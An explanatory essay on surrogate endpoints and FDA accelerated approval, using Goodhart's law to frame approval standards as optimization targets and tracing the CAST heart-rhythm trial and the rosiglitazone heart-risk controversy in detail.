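# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval as targets for optimization

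## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Trials of blood pressure pills measure blood pressure, although the pills are meant to prevent strokes and heart attacks. Trials of cancer drugs often measure tumor size, although patients take the drugs to live longer or better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many drugs based on such measurements. Some of those drugs saved many lives. Others did nothing for patients, and a few killed some of the people who took them even as the measurement improved. Statisticians and doctors have argued since the 1980s about how to tell these cases apart in advance. The argument has gained a new audience now that companies use AI systems to design molecules that score well on measurable properties.

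### Endpoints and how trials measure them

An endpoint is the result that a trial sets out to measure. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, defines a clinical endpoint as one that directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Death and broken hips are examples. A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a laboratory result, scan, physical sign or other measure that researchers expect to predict clinical benefit but that does not measure it directly. Hemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, is a surrogate in diabetes trials. Patients can't feel their hemoglobin A1c, but high values are associated with blindness, kidney failure and heart disease.

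FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has enough trial evidence for FDA to treat it as a known predictor of benefit. Blood pressure qualifies because trials of many different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes and heart disease. A reasonably likely surrogate has weaker support. One example is a tuberculosis test that checks whether bacteria still grow from what the patient coughs up. FDA accepts the result as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will clear. Many other measurements meet neither standard, and FDA will not approve a drug based on them. FDA gives the example of body temperature. It tracks an infection quite well in an untreated patient, but a fever-reducing pill lowers it without treating the infection.

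A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to receive either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. This makes the two groups similar at the start in age, severity of illness and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Some chance differences remain, but they tend to be smaller in larger trials. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Without random assignment, a difference between patients who took the drug and those who did not may have another cause, such as doctors prescribing it to sicker patients.

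Trials that count deaths or other events usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio is that rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. If the event is death, a ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.75 means treated patients died at a 25% lower rate, and 1.40 means they died at a 40% higher rate. Researchers report a 95% confidence interval around the ratio to show how precise it is. An interval from 0.60 to 0.94 points to a benefit, while one from 0.80 to 1.30 is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a modest harm. Because the ratio is relative, 0.5 can describe a fall from 2 deaths to 1 among a thousand patients, or from 20 to about 11 among a hundred.

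### Why trials use surrogates

Osteoporosis weakens the bones, and trials of drugs for it can be smaller, shorter and less expensive if they use a surrogate endpoint. The outcome that matters is fracture, but most patients don't break a bone in any given year, so a trial that counts fractures has to follow many people for a long time. According to *Proxy Praxis*, an essay series from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often run for three to five years or more, and cost more than $500 million. A trial that instead used a scan to measure bone mineral density, the surrogate, might need 500 to 1,000 participants, take less than 18 months, and cost less than $100 million.

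That time estimate now looks optimistic. On December 19, 2025, the FDA accepted the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months as a validated surrogate for trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). The FDA says fracture trials take two to five years, so using the surrogate may save little time in some cases, and most of the gain comes from enrolling fewer people.

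Winning FDA's acceptance of bone density as a surrogate endpoint took twelve years, even though doctors had used the measurement routinely since the 1980s and the evidence already existed. SABRE, a group of academics founded in 2013, had to locate the data company by company. The group eventually pooled 52 randomized trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, and found that drugs that raised density more also prevented more fractures. According to IFP, the group had gathered and analyzed its data by 2018, and FDA's qualification process took the next seven years.

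Caution was justified because, in an earlier trial, fluoride had raised bone density but failed to reduce fractures. IFP explains that fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. The think tank regards fluoride as an exception because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth. It also argues that current animal tests would stop a similar compound before it reached patients. That seems fair, but the protection then comes from knowledge of how a drug works and tests of bone strength, neither of which a density scan provides.

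Large trials also reveal harms that small ones miss. Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women in its program for odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that met its efficacy goals. A later safety analysis found an increased risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned the drug. A bone density trial with a thousand women would probably have recorded too few strokes for anyone to notice the increase. The increased risk is an off-pathway effect, meaning a drug effect that does not run through the surrogate, so even a well-validated bone measurement cannot predict it.

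### The two routes to approval

Under US law, companies can use a surrogate to get a drug approved in two main ways. Both require substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, but they differ in what effect the company must show. For traditional approval, it must show an effect on a clinical endpoint or on a validated surrogate. Once FDA grants traditional approval, the company generally doesn't have to provide further proof that patients benefit.

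FDA created accelerated approval by regulation in 1992 in response to AIDS, when patients were dying before conventional trials could produce results. Congress wrote the pathway into statute in 1997. It covers drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, and it lets FDA approve them based on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. FDA may also accept an early clinical result, such as short-term relief in a chronic disease, if it is likely to predict a lasting one. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to establish whether patients benefit, and the drug's label must describe the uncertainty. The trial generally measures a clinical endpoint, although FDA allows that further evaluation, such as a longer trial, may be enough in some cases. FDA may withdraw the approval if the confirmatory trial fails or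 the company does not pursue it diligently.

A confirmatory trial is hard to run once a drug is on sale, because few patients will accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo when a pharmacy can supply the drug. A 2022 reform law therefore let FDA require that the trial be underway before approval. In another draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), FDA said that it generally intends to require this, and that "underway" means at least that enrollment has begun and that timely completion is realistic. The European Union has a comparable arrangement, the conditional marketing authorization, which it renews each year while the company completes the evidence.

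Several notorious failures of surrogate endpoints did not involve accelerated approval. The heart rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide reached the US market in the 1980s, before the pathway existed. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes pill later suspected of causing heart attacks, received traditional approval in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. None of these drugs was subject to the safeguard of a mandatory confirmatory trial.

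The same gap is wide in cancer today. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated approvals. Most were traditional, and most rested on surrogates, so FDA often accepted a surrogate without requiring anyone to check it afterwards, and a debate confined to accelerated approval would miss much of the problem.

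### Which surrogates FDA accepts

Since 2018, FDA has published a list of the surrogate endpoints it accepts and updated it every six months. Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022) describe in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* how they and their FDA colleagues compiled the list from drug labels, guidances, meeting records and reviewers' memories. The list covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group. The entries below come from FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

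| Disease | Surrogate | Route | Type of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Blood pressure | Traditional | Any mechanism |
| High cholesterol | LDL cholesterol in the blood | Traditional | Lipid-lowering |
| HIV infection | Undetectable HIV RNA in the blood | Traditional | Antiviral |
| Alzheimer's disease | Reduction in amyloid plaques in the brain | Accelerated | Monoclonal antibody |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Dystrophin, a protein, in muscle | Accelerated | Antisense oligonucleotide |

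The last column matters because FDA accepts a surrogate for a particular disease and, in most rows, a particular kind of drug. It decides each new case separately and accepts only a few surrogates, such as blood pressure, regardless of the drug's mechanism. The list is of limited use for estimating how often surrogates fail, because FDA leaves out those that supported an accelerated approval and then failed in confirmatory trials. The remaining surrogates have either held up in trials or not yet been tested in one.

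FDA describes the decision that a new surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit as a matter of judgment. Reviewers first consider how well scientists understand the disease and the surrogate's part in it. The role of high uric acid in gout is easy to assess. A disease with several causal pathways is harder, because a drug may act on only one of them. Reviewers also look for a consistent correlation between the surrogate and the clinical outcome, but the agency warns that correlation is not enough, citing drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats or raised HDL ("good") cholesterol without the expected benefit to the heart. Evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicted a benefit with another drug, especially a related one, is more persuasive. The strongest support usually comes from trials of effective treatments in which larger changes in the surrogate went with larger benefits.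 Reviewers also consider the size and duration of the drug's effect.

For rare diseases, such trials often do not exist. FDA then gives more weight to animal models and the biology of the disease, and for some gene therapies it may accept a surrogate without clinical data linking it to benefit. This is understandable, since the alternative may be no treatment, but it means FDA relies most on biological theory where it has the fewest trials to correct it. FDA sets no numerical threshold for any of these factors because, it says, the evidence needed varies from case to case, so two competent reviewers can disagree about the same file.

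FDA issued both guidances as drafts, which do not bind the agency or companies. Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (2026) noted in May 2026 that the agency had not finalized the December 2024 draft. The status of the January 2025 draft is less clear. A separate 2026 draft on the evidence needed for approval calls clinical endpoints "preferred when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this could signal a broader change in FDA's approach to accelerated approval (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

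### How many drugs take the accelerated route

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) counts 278 accelerated approvals. Each approval is for a specific use, so one drug can appear several times. FDA had converted 139 of the approvals, or half, to traditional approval after a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 had been withdrawn, and 107 still awaited confirmation. Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work at the drug company Amgen, conclude that the program has largely succeeded.

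The figure of one half is hard to interpret, because 167 of the 278 approvals came in the last ten years of the period and many of the confirmatory trials had not finished. The older approvals are more informative. Of the 111 granted before 2012, FDA had converted 88 (79%) to full approval, and 18 (16%) had been withdrawn. Even these numbers are an uncertain guide to the present, because the pathway's main use has shifted from infectious diseases, which accounted for 65% of approvals in the first decade, to cancer, which accounted for 83% in the most recent one. For cancer alone, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that 61% of the 166 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2022 had been converted by August 2024 and 18% had been withdrawn. Conversion means FDA judged that a trial had confirmed the drug's benefit, which does not always mean that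 patients lived longer.

The total had reached 333 approvals by June 30, 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) puts the number of drugs now on the market under the pathway at about 200. That figure comes from sources published in 2022 and probably includes drugs that had already converted to traditional approval, given that only 107 approvals were unconfirmed at the end of 2021.

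### Approval standards as targets

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a central bank relies on them to control the economy. The general form of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. The law applies to any proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure, including a surrogate endpoint.

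An approval standard is a target because a company that meets it may sell the drug and one that misses it may lose most of what it spent. The pressure begins years before FDA sees any data. Chemists keep the molecules that move the surrogate most and drop those that fail to move it. Researchers in early trials choose a dose by the same measure, and the company then chooses the patients, comparison treatment and length of the main trial to help show an effect on it. These choices can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. They favor molecules that move the surrogate by any mechanism, but the correlation that made the surrogate attractive often came from patients in whom nobody was trying to change it. Fluoride, for example, would have passed all of these filters if judged on bone density alone.

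A surrogate loses more of its predictive value under this pressure when there are more ways to move it without helping the patient, and when companies search for those ways more thoroughly. Some surrogates lose little. Companies have been developing drugs against high blood pressure since the 1950s, and drugs that lower it by different mechanisms still prevent strokes.

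## Heart rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

In the 1980s many cardiologists thought that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack was as sensible as lowering high blood pressure. Extra beats predicted sudden death and several drugs suppressed them, so they reasoned that the drugs should save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this reasoning in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. By the end of April 1989 it had stopped two of the trial's three drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo.

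### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and survivors often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Many patients don't feel these beats. Hospitals introduced heart rhythm monitoring in the late 1960s, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, and doctors came to treat extra beats as a warning of ventricular fibrillation. This chaotic rhythm stops the heart from pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal beat.

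Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites research linking short runs of extra beats, recorded more than a week after a heart attack, to twice the usual risk of sudden death. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial from the Cleveland Clinic, notes that frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so the link did not arise only because weaker hearts produce more extra beats. Beta blockers, which slow the heart and can steady its rhythm, also prolonged survival after a heart attack. This seemed to support the theory, although nobody knew whether the drugs worked by suppressing arrhythmias or in some other way.

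None of this showed that removing the extra beats would remove the danger. An extra beat can set off fibrillation, but it may also be only a sign of scarred muscle that is dangerous for other reasons. A drug that stops the beats doesn't remove the scar. A 1983 review of the existing trials found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Some trials that pointed to extra deaths had stayed unpublished for commercial reasons.

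FDA nonetheless accepted the suppression of extra beats as evidence that a drug worked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of that decision. FDA and the drug companies held a conference on whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. According to Holman, companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, most speakers favored counting extra beats, which was cheaper, and the cardiologist prevented critical discussion of that endpoint. Several FDA staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, wanted to suppress them in only a minority of patients. Leefmann assumes that Holman's history is correct and does not check it.

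Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythms. It had also approved them for milder rhythms that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk that the drug would make the rhythm worse. According to Maloney, the companies marketed both drugs vigorously, with advertisements that played down this risk, and doctors also used them widely against harmless extra beats.

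### Selecting the drugs and the patients

Before committing to a large trial, the institute ran a smaller one, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS). Ten centers randomly assigned 502 recent heart attack survivors to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo. *Recruitment and baseline description of patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study* (1988) defines success as at least 70% fewer extra beats and more than 90% fewer runs of them. If a patient's first drug failed, the investigators tried a second.

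Flecainide succeeded in 83% of patients, moricizine in 66%, imipramine in 52% and the placebo in 37%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). Encainide also did clearly better than the placebo, and patients tolerated both encainide and flecainide particularly well. The investigators dropped imipramine and took the other three drugs into CAST. The pilot had roughly a hundred patients in each group, too few to show whether any of the drugs prevented deaths.

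More than a third of the patients on placebo met the definition of success, because the frequency of extra beats varies a lot and tended to fall over the year. Some of the apparent responders in the drug groups would therefore have improved without the drugs, which should have been a warning about the measurement.

CAST selected its patients by the same measure. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Most also had a weakened heart. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main comparison, where they were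 randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. Those with partial suppression went into a separate substudy.

The drugs in CAST were chosen because they suppressed extra beats, and the trial compared deaths only among patients in whom they had already done so. If suppressing extra beats saved lives in any group, it should have done so in this one.

Many doctors thought it unethical to give some of these patients a placebo. If suppressing arrhythmias prevented sudden death, as they believed, the placebo group would go without a lifesaving treatment, and in CAST the doctor would be taking away a drug that had just suppressed that patient's arrhythmia. Yet doctors disagreed about the right treatment. In a survey of US cardiologists, about half of the 252 who replied said they treated patients like those in CAST with antiarrhythmic drugs, a category that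 included beta blockers. A trial without a placebo group could only have compared the drugs with one another, and two drugs that were about equally deadly would both have looked acceptable.

### What CAST found

The trial's safety board reviewed the deaths in April 1989 and found, to its surprise, that far more patients had died on encainide or flecainide than on a placebo. The institute stopped both drugs that month. The final analysis covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of 10 months. NEJM Journal Watch reports 63 deaths among the 755 patients on either drug and 26 among the 743 on a placebo.

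| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on the placebo. That difference of 4.8 percentage points means the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* gives one in 29, which matches the figure for deaths from arrhythmia alone.

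Trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate it, but exaggeration cannot account for all of the harm here. Wiki Journal Club reports that the risk on the drugs was 2.38 times the risk on a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.59 to 3.57. Even the bottom of that range is a large increase for drugs that doctors were giving to people with no symptoms.

The placebo group did unusually well. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that its rate of arrhythmic death was about as low as that of heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia in earlier trials. This was probably partly because of how CAST chose its patients. A later analysis of CAST and its successor found that people whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third less risk of arrhythmic death than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress,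 after adjustment for other differences. Any doctor who judged the drugs by experience would have been misled, because patients who responded did live longer than those who did not, but were at lower risk to begin with.

Placebo patients who had more frequent extra beats at the start of the trial did not die at a higher rate than those who had fewer. But only 26 patients in this group died, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate association between extra beats and death.

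### Moricizine and CAST-II

Moricizine stayed in the trial because the early data showed no clear excess of deaths among patients taking it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with moricizine alone, as CAST-II, and changed the design. They enrolled patients who had weaker hearts and whose heart attacks were more recent. These patients were more likely to develop serious arrhythmias and so had more to gain. The investigators also allowed a higher dose and added a placebo group to the opening stage, when patients first took the drug.

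That last change exposed a danger that the first trial could not have measured. During the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped CAST-II early, partly because of these deaths and partly because they estimated that continuing had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). This difference could easily be due to chance.

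In the original CAST, every patient took an active drug during the opening stage, so anyone who died then never reached the randomized comparison. If encainide and flecainide also killed people in the first days of treatment, the figure of one extra death in 21 excludes those deaths.

### How a rhythm drug can cause a fatal rhythm

Proarrhythmia is a rhythm disturbance that a rhythm drug causes or makes worse. The likely explanation in CAST involves sodium channels, which are pores in the outer membrane of each heart muscle cell. Sodium flowing in through them makes the cell fire, which triggers neighboring cells and spreads an electrical signal through the muscle. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine block some of these channels, which suppresses extra beats but also slows the signal.

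In a healthy heart, the signal sweeps through the ventricles once and dies out, because muscle that has just fired needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. Near the site of a heart attack, one route may be blocked, and the signal may travel more slowly through damaged muscle instead. If it comes back around late enough, the muscle where it started has recovered and fires again. The signal can then keep circling, which cardiologists call re-entry, and drive the ventricles so fast that they stop pumping properly or begin to fibrillate. A drug that slows the signal makes a late return more likely, so it can create the conditions for a fatal rhythm even while eliminating the extra beats on a patient's recording. This is an off-pathway effect, because the harm does not result from the drug's effect on the extra beats.

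Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, consider this mechanism biologically coherent. The drugs were especially dangerous for patients with non-Q-wave heart attacks, which they take as a sign that muscle still short of blood was a major part of the problem. But re-entry doesn't account for about a third of the excess deaths in CAST, which came from other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack. These drugs also weaken the heart's contractions. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect*, a simulation study, describes the relative importance of the two effects as still controversial.

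Encainide and moricizine are no longer on the market, but doctors still prescribe flecainide for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, mainly in people with otherwise healthy hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that guidelines have applied the findings of CAST to many heart conditions that the trial did not study, and Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. They may be right, but most of their evidence comes from patients whose doctors had already judged flecainide safe for them. In one large cohort, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did much worse on flecainide and related drugs than on sotalol, a different kind of rhythm drug.

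### Why nobody had noticed

Doctors knew that rhythm drugs could make rhythms worse. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey of US medical centers, found that 98% of the 65 cardiologists who replied had seen this happen in their own patients. But Pratt and Moye report that company data on more than 3,000 patients taking encainide or flecainide had shown no sign of a danger on this scale.

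One reason is that sudden death is common after a heart attack, with or without a drug. Within a year, 19% of patients in the CAPS placebo group had a serious event, such as death or heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a rhythm drug if they had been taking one. When a drug does cause such an event, a doctor can just as easily blame the patient's heart disease. The deaths in CAST were also spread over the whole trial, so there was no suspicious cluster around the start of treatment.

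Milder warning signs were missing too. Patients on encainide or flecainide had no more fainting, nonfatal rhythm disturbances or new heart attacks than patients on a placebo. A doctor who monitored all of these and the extra beats would have thought the drug was working.

### How many people died

According to Maloney, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the institute announced the results. The FDA and the companies urged doctors to stop using the drugs except for immediately life-threatening rhythms. Many doctors and patients learned of the danger from newspapers and television.

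Estimates of the national death toll are extrapolations and are disputed. In the book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs had killed more than 50,000 people in two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the late 1980s, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

The CAST figures alone do not support that many deaths from the two drugs. If 200,000 people took them and all faced the excess risk seen in the trial, the drugs would have caused about 9,700 deaths in ten months, or nearly 12,000 in a year. The true number was probably lower, because many people took the drugs for other rhythm disorders and may never have had a heart attack. Moore's total is plausible only if the older rhythm drugs, which CAST did not test, also killed many people.

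Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics. The US death rate from coronary disease fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had fallen by 75%. They found no temporary rise and concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

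That conclusion is too strong. Six thousand deaths a year is only two or three per 100,000 Americans, and ruling out such a small change requires assuming that the death rate would otherwise have fallen in a straight line. The new drugs also largely replaced older ones of the same broad class, whose total sales were falling slightly before CAST. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would not have changed the national death rate. The statistics are evidence against the largest estimates for encainide and flecainide, but they are consistent with a death toll in the thousands.

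## Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

In 1999, ten years after CAST, FDA approved the diabetes pill rosiglitazone based on its ability to lower blood sugar. This surrogate had far better support than the suppression of extra heartbeats. Large randomized trials had found that lowering blood sugar protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but they had not settled whether it prevents heart attacks. In 2007, two researchers reported that rosiglitazone might be causing heart attacks.

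### What HbA1c measures

Sugar in the blood attaches to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and stays there for the life of the cell. Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, so it changes slowly, while blood sugar can change with every meal. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), a draft guidance on endpoints, therefore advises companies to measure HbA1c after at least 12 weeks on a stable dose. Most trials compare the groups after six months.

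Diabetes damages small blood vessels, which can lead to blindness, kidney failure and nerve damage. It also damages large arteries, which can lead to heart attacks and strokes. The evidence for HbA1c as a surrogate mainly concerns small-vessel damage. In 1993, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial found that intensive treatment to lower blood sugar reduced this damage in type 1 diabetes. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study found the same in type 2 diabetes in 1998. Based on these two trials, the FDA treats HbA1c as a validated surrogate for small-vessel disease and grants traditional approval to drugs that lower it.

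*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reports that more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes. HbA1c was a validated surrogate for other complications of diabetes, but not for cardiovascular ones.

### How rosiglitazone reached the market

Rosiglitazone makes the body more responsive to insulin by activating PPAR-gamma. This protein turns dozens of genes up or down, so the drug had many possible off-pathway effects. Troglitazone, an earlier drug of the same class, was withdrawn from the US market because it damaged the liver. Rosiglitazone causes some patients to retain fluid, which strains the heart. At the higher dose it also raised LDL cholesterol by an average of 18.6% compared with a placebo, so one surrogate for heart disease worsened while blood sugar improved.

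Five of the trials behind the US approval included 1,967 patients on rosiglitazone and 793 on other treatments or a placebo, too few to measure an effect on heart attacks. In 2000, European regulators also approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar, but they asked for a long-term study of heart disease and death, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. That study became the RECORD trial. Its design paper, *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiac Outcomes and Regulation of Glycaemia in Diabetes (RECORD)* (2005), noted that the drug seemed to improve some other markers of heart risk, so a benefit was also plausible.

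### The 2007 meta-analysis

Before RECORD ended, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic searched FDA documents, published papers and an online registry run by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. They found 48 suitable randomized trials lasting more than 24 weeks. Six had no recorded heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, so Nissen and Wolski pooled the other 42.

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (15,560 patients) | Comparison (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
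|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |

The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. When events are as rare as these, an odds ratio of 1.43 means roughly a 43% higher risk. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The confidence interval for heart attacks barely excludes 1, and the interval for cardiovascular deaths includes it.

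Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial before combining the results. Simply adding up patients from different trials gives misleading totals, which seem to contradict the result: 0.55% of patients on rosiglitazone had a heart attack, compared with 0.59% of the others. One large, long trial had twice as many patients on the comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone, which added many heart attacks to the comparison total, while most of the short trials had more patients on rosiglitazone.

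Nissen and Wolski's result was still fragile because they had only summaries of the trials, and in most of the trials no independent committee had checked the diagnoses. They acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the odds ratios.

The choice of statistical method mattered too. An odds ratio can't be calculated for a trial in which neither group had any events, so the original analysis left such trials out, but a trial with no heart attacks is some evidence that any added risk is small. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, added 12 trials without events and measured the difference in absolute risk instead. Rosiglitazone still looked harmful, but the increases in heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were not statistically significant. When they kept only comparisons in which the groups differed only in rosiglitazone, the odds ratios rose, and the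 increase in cardiovascular deaths became significant as well.

Both choices are defensible. Almost all of the estimates suggested harm, but Friedrich and colleagues could not say how much. In one analysis they estimated one extra heart attack for every 476 patients treated, with a confidence interval from 244 to 10,000. CAST had found about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Statisticians still use these data to test their methods. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (Röver, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 28% had no major cardiovascular events and another 39% had events in only one group. In two-thirds of the trials, patients in the comparison group dropped out at a higher rate than patients on rosiglitazone. This could make rosiglitazone look worse than it is, because a heart attack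 is more likely to be recorded in patients who stay in a trial longer.

### What RECORD found

RECORD was large and long enough to provide better evidence. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports on its 4,447 patients, all already taking one of two standard drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. The investigators randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or the other standard drug, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years.

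Patients on rosiglitazone had lower HbA1c at five years, but they were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes about as often as the comparison group. This was the main outcome, and it occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.85–1.16). For heart attacks, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80–1.63), which is compatible with a modest benefit or with the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. Heart failure that led to hospitalization or death was about twice as common on rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29 (hazard ratio 2.10, 1.35–3.27). Women taking rosiglitazone also broke more bones.

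GlaxoSmithKline paid for RECORD, and both doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected which events they reported. In 2010 some FDA scientists called the trial unreliable because of underreported heart attacks and other flaws, while senior officials generally accepted the results, according to Medical Xpress (2013). FDA asked for an outside review, and researchers at Duke University reassessed the events and largely confirmed the original findings. Their review gave some reassurance about how the investigators had classified events, but it could not fully make up for any events that nobody recorded.

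*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the best later evidence, using individual patient records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. Earlier meta-analyses had relied on company summaries for 29 trials, and in 26 of these the patient records contained more heart attacks than the summaries did. Even so, the odds ratio for heart attack was only 1.17 (0.92–1.51), and adding trials that had only summary data lowered it to 1.09 (0.88–1.35). The odds ratio for heart failure was 1.54 (1.14–2.09).

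Rosiglitazone causes heart failure, probably through fluid retention. Any increase in heart attacks is probably well below 43% and may be zero. Pioglitazone, a drug of the same class that also lowers HbA1c, causes fluid retention and heart failure too. But in a large trial it reduced the combined rate of heart attack, stroke and death by 16%. That was a secondary result in a trial that narrowly missed its main goal, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference between the two drugs from their effects on HbA1c.

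### Withdrawal in Europe, restriction in the US

An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The agency added its most prominent type of warning to the label that year. In 2010 European regulators took the drug off the market, while the FDA kept it on sale but restricted who could receive it. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, write that rosiglitazone left the market after both agencies reassessed it, but it stayed on the US market.

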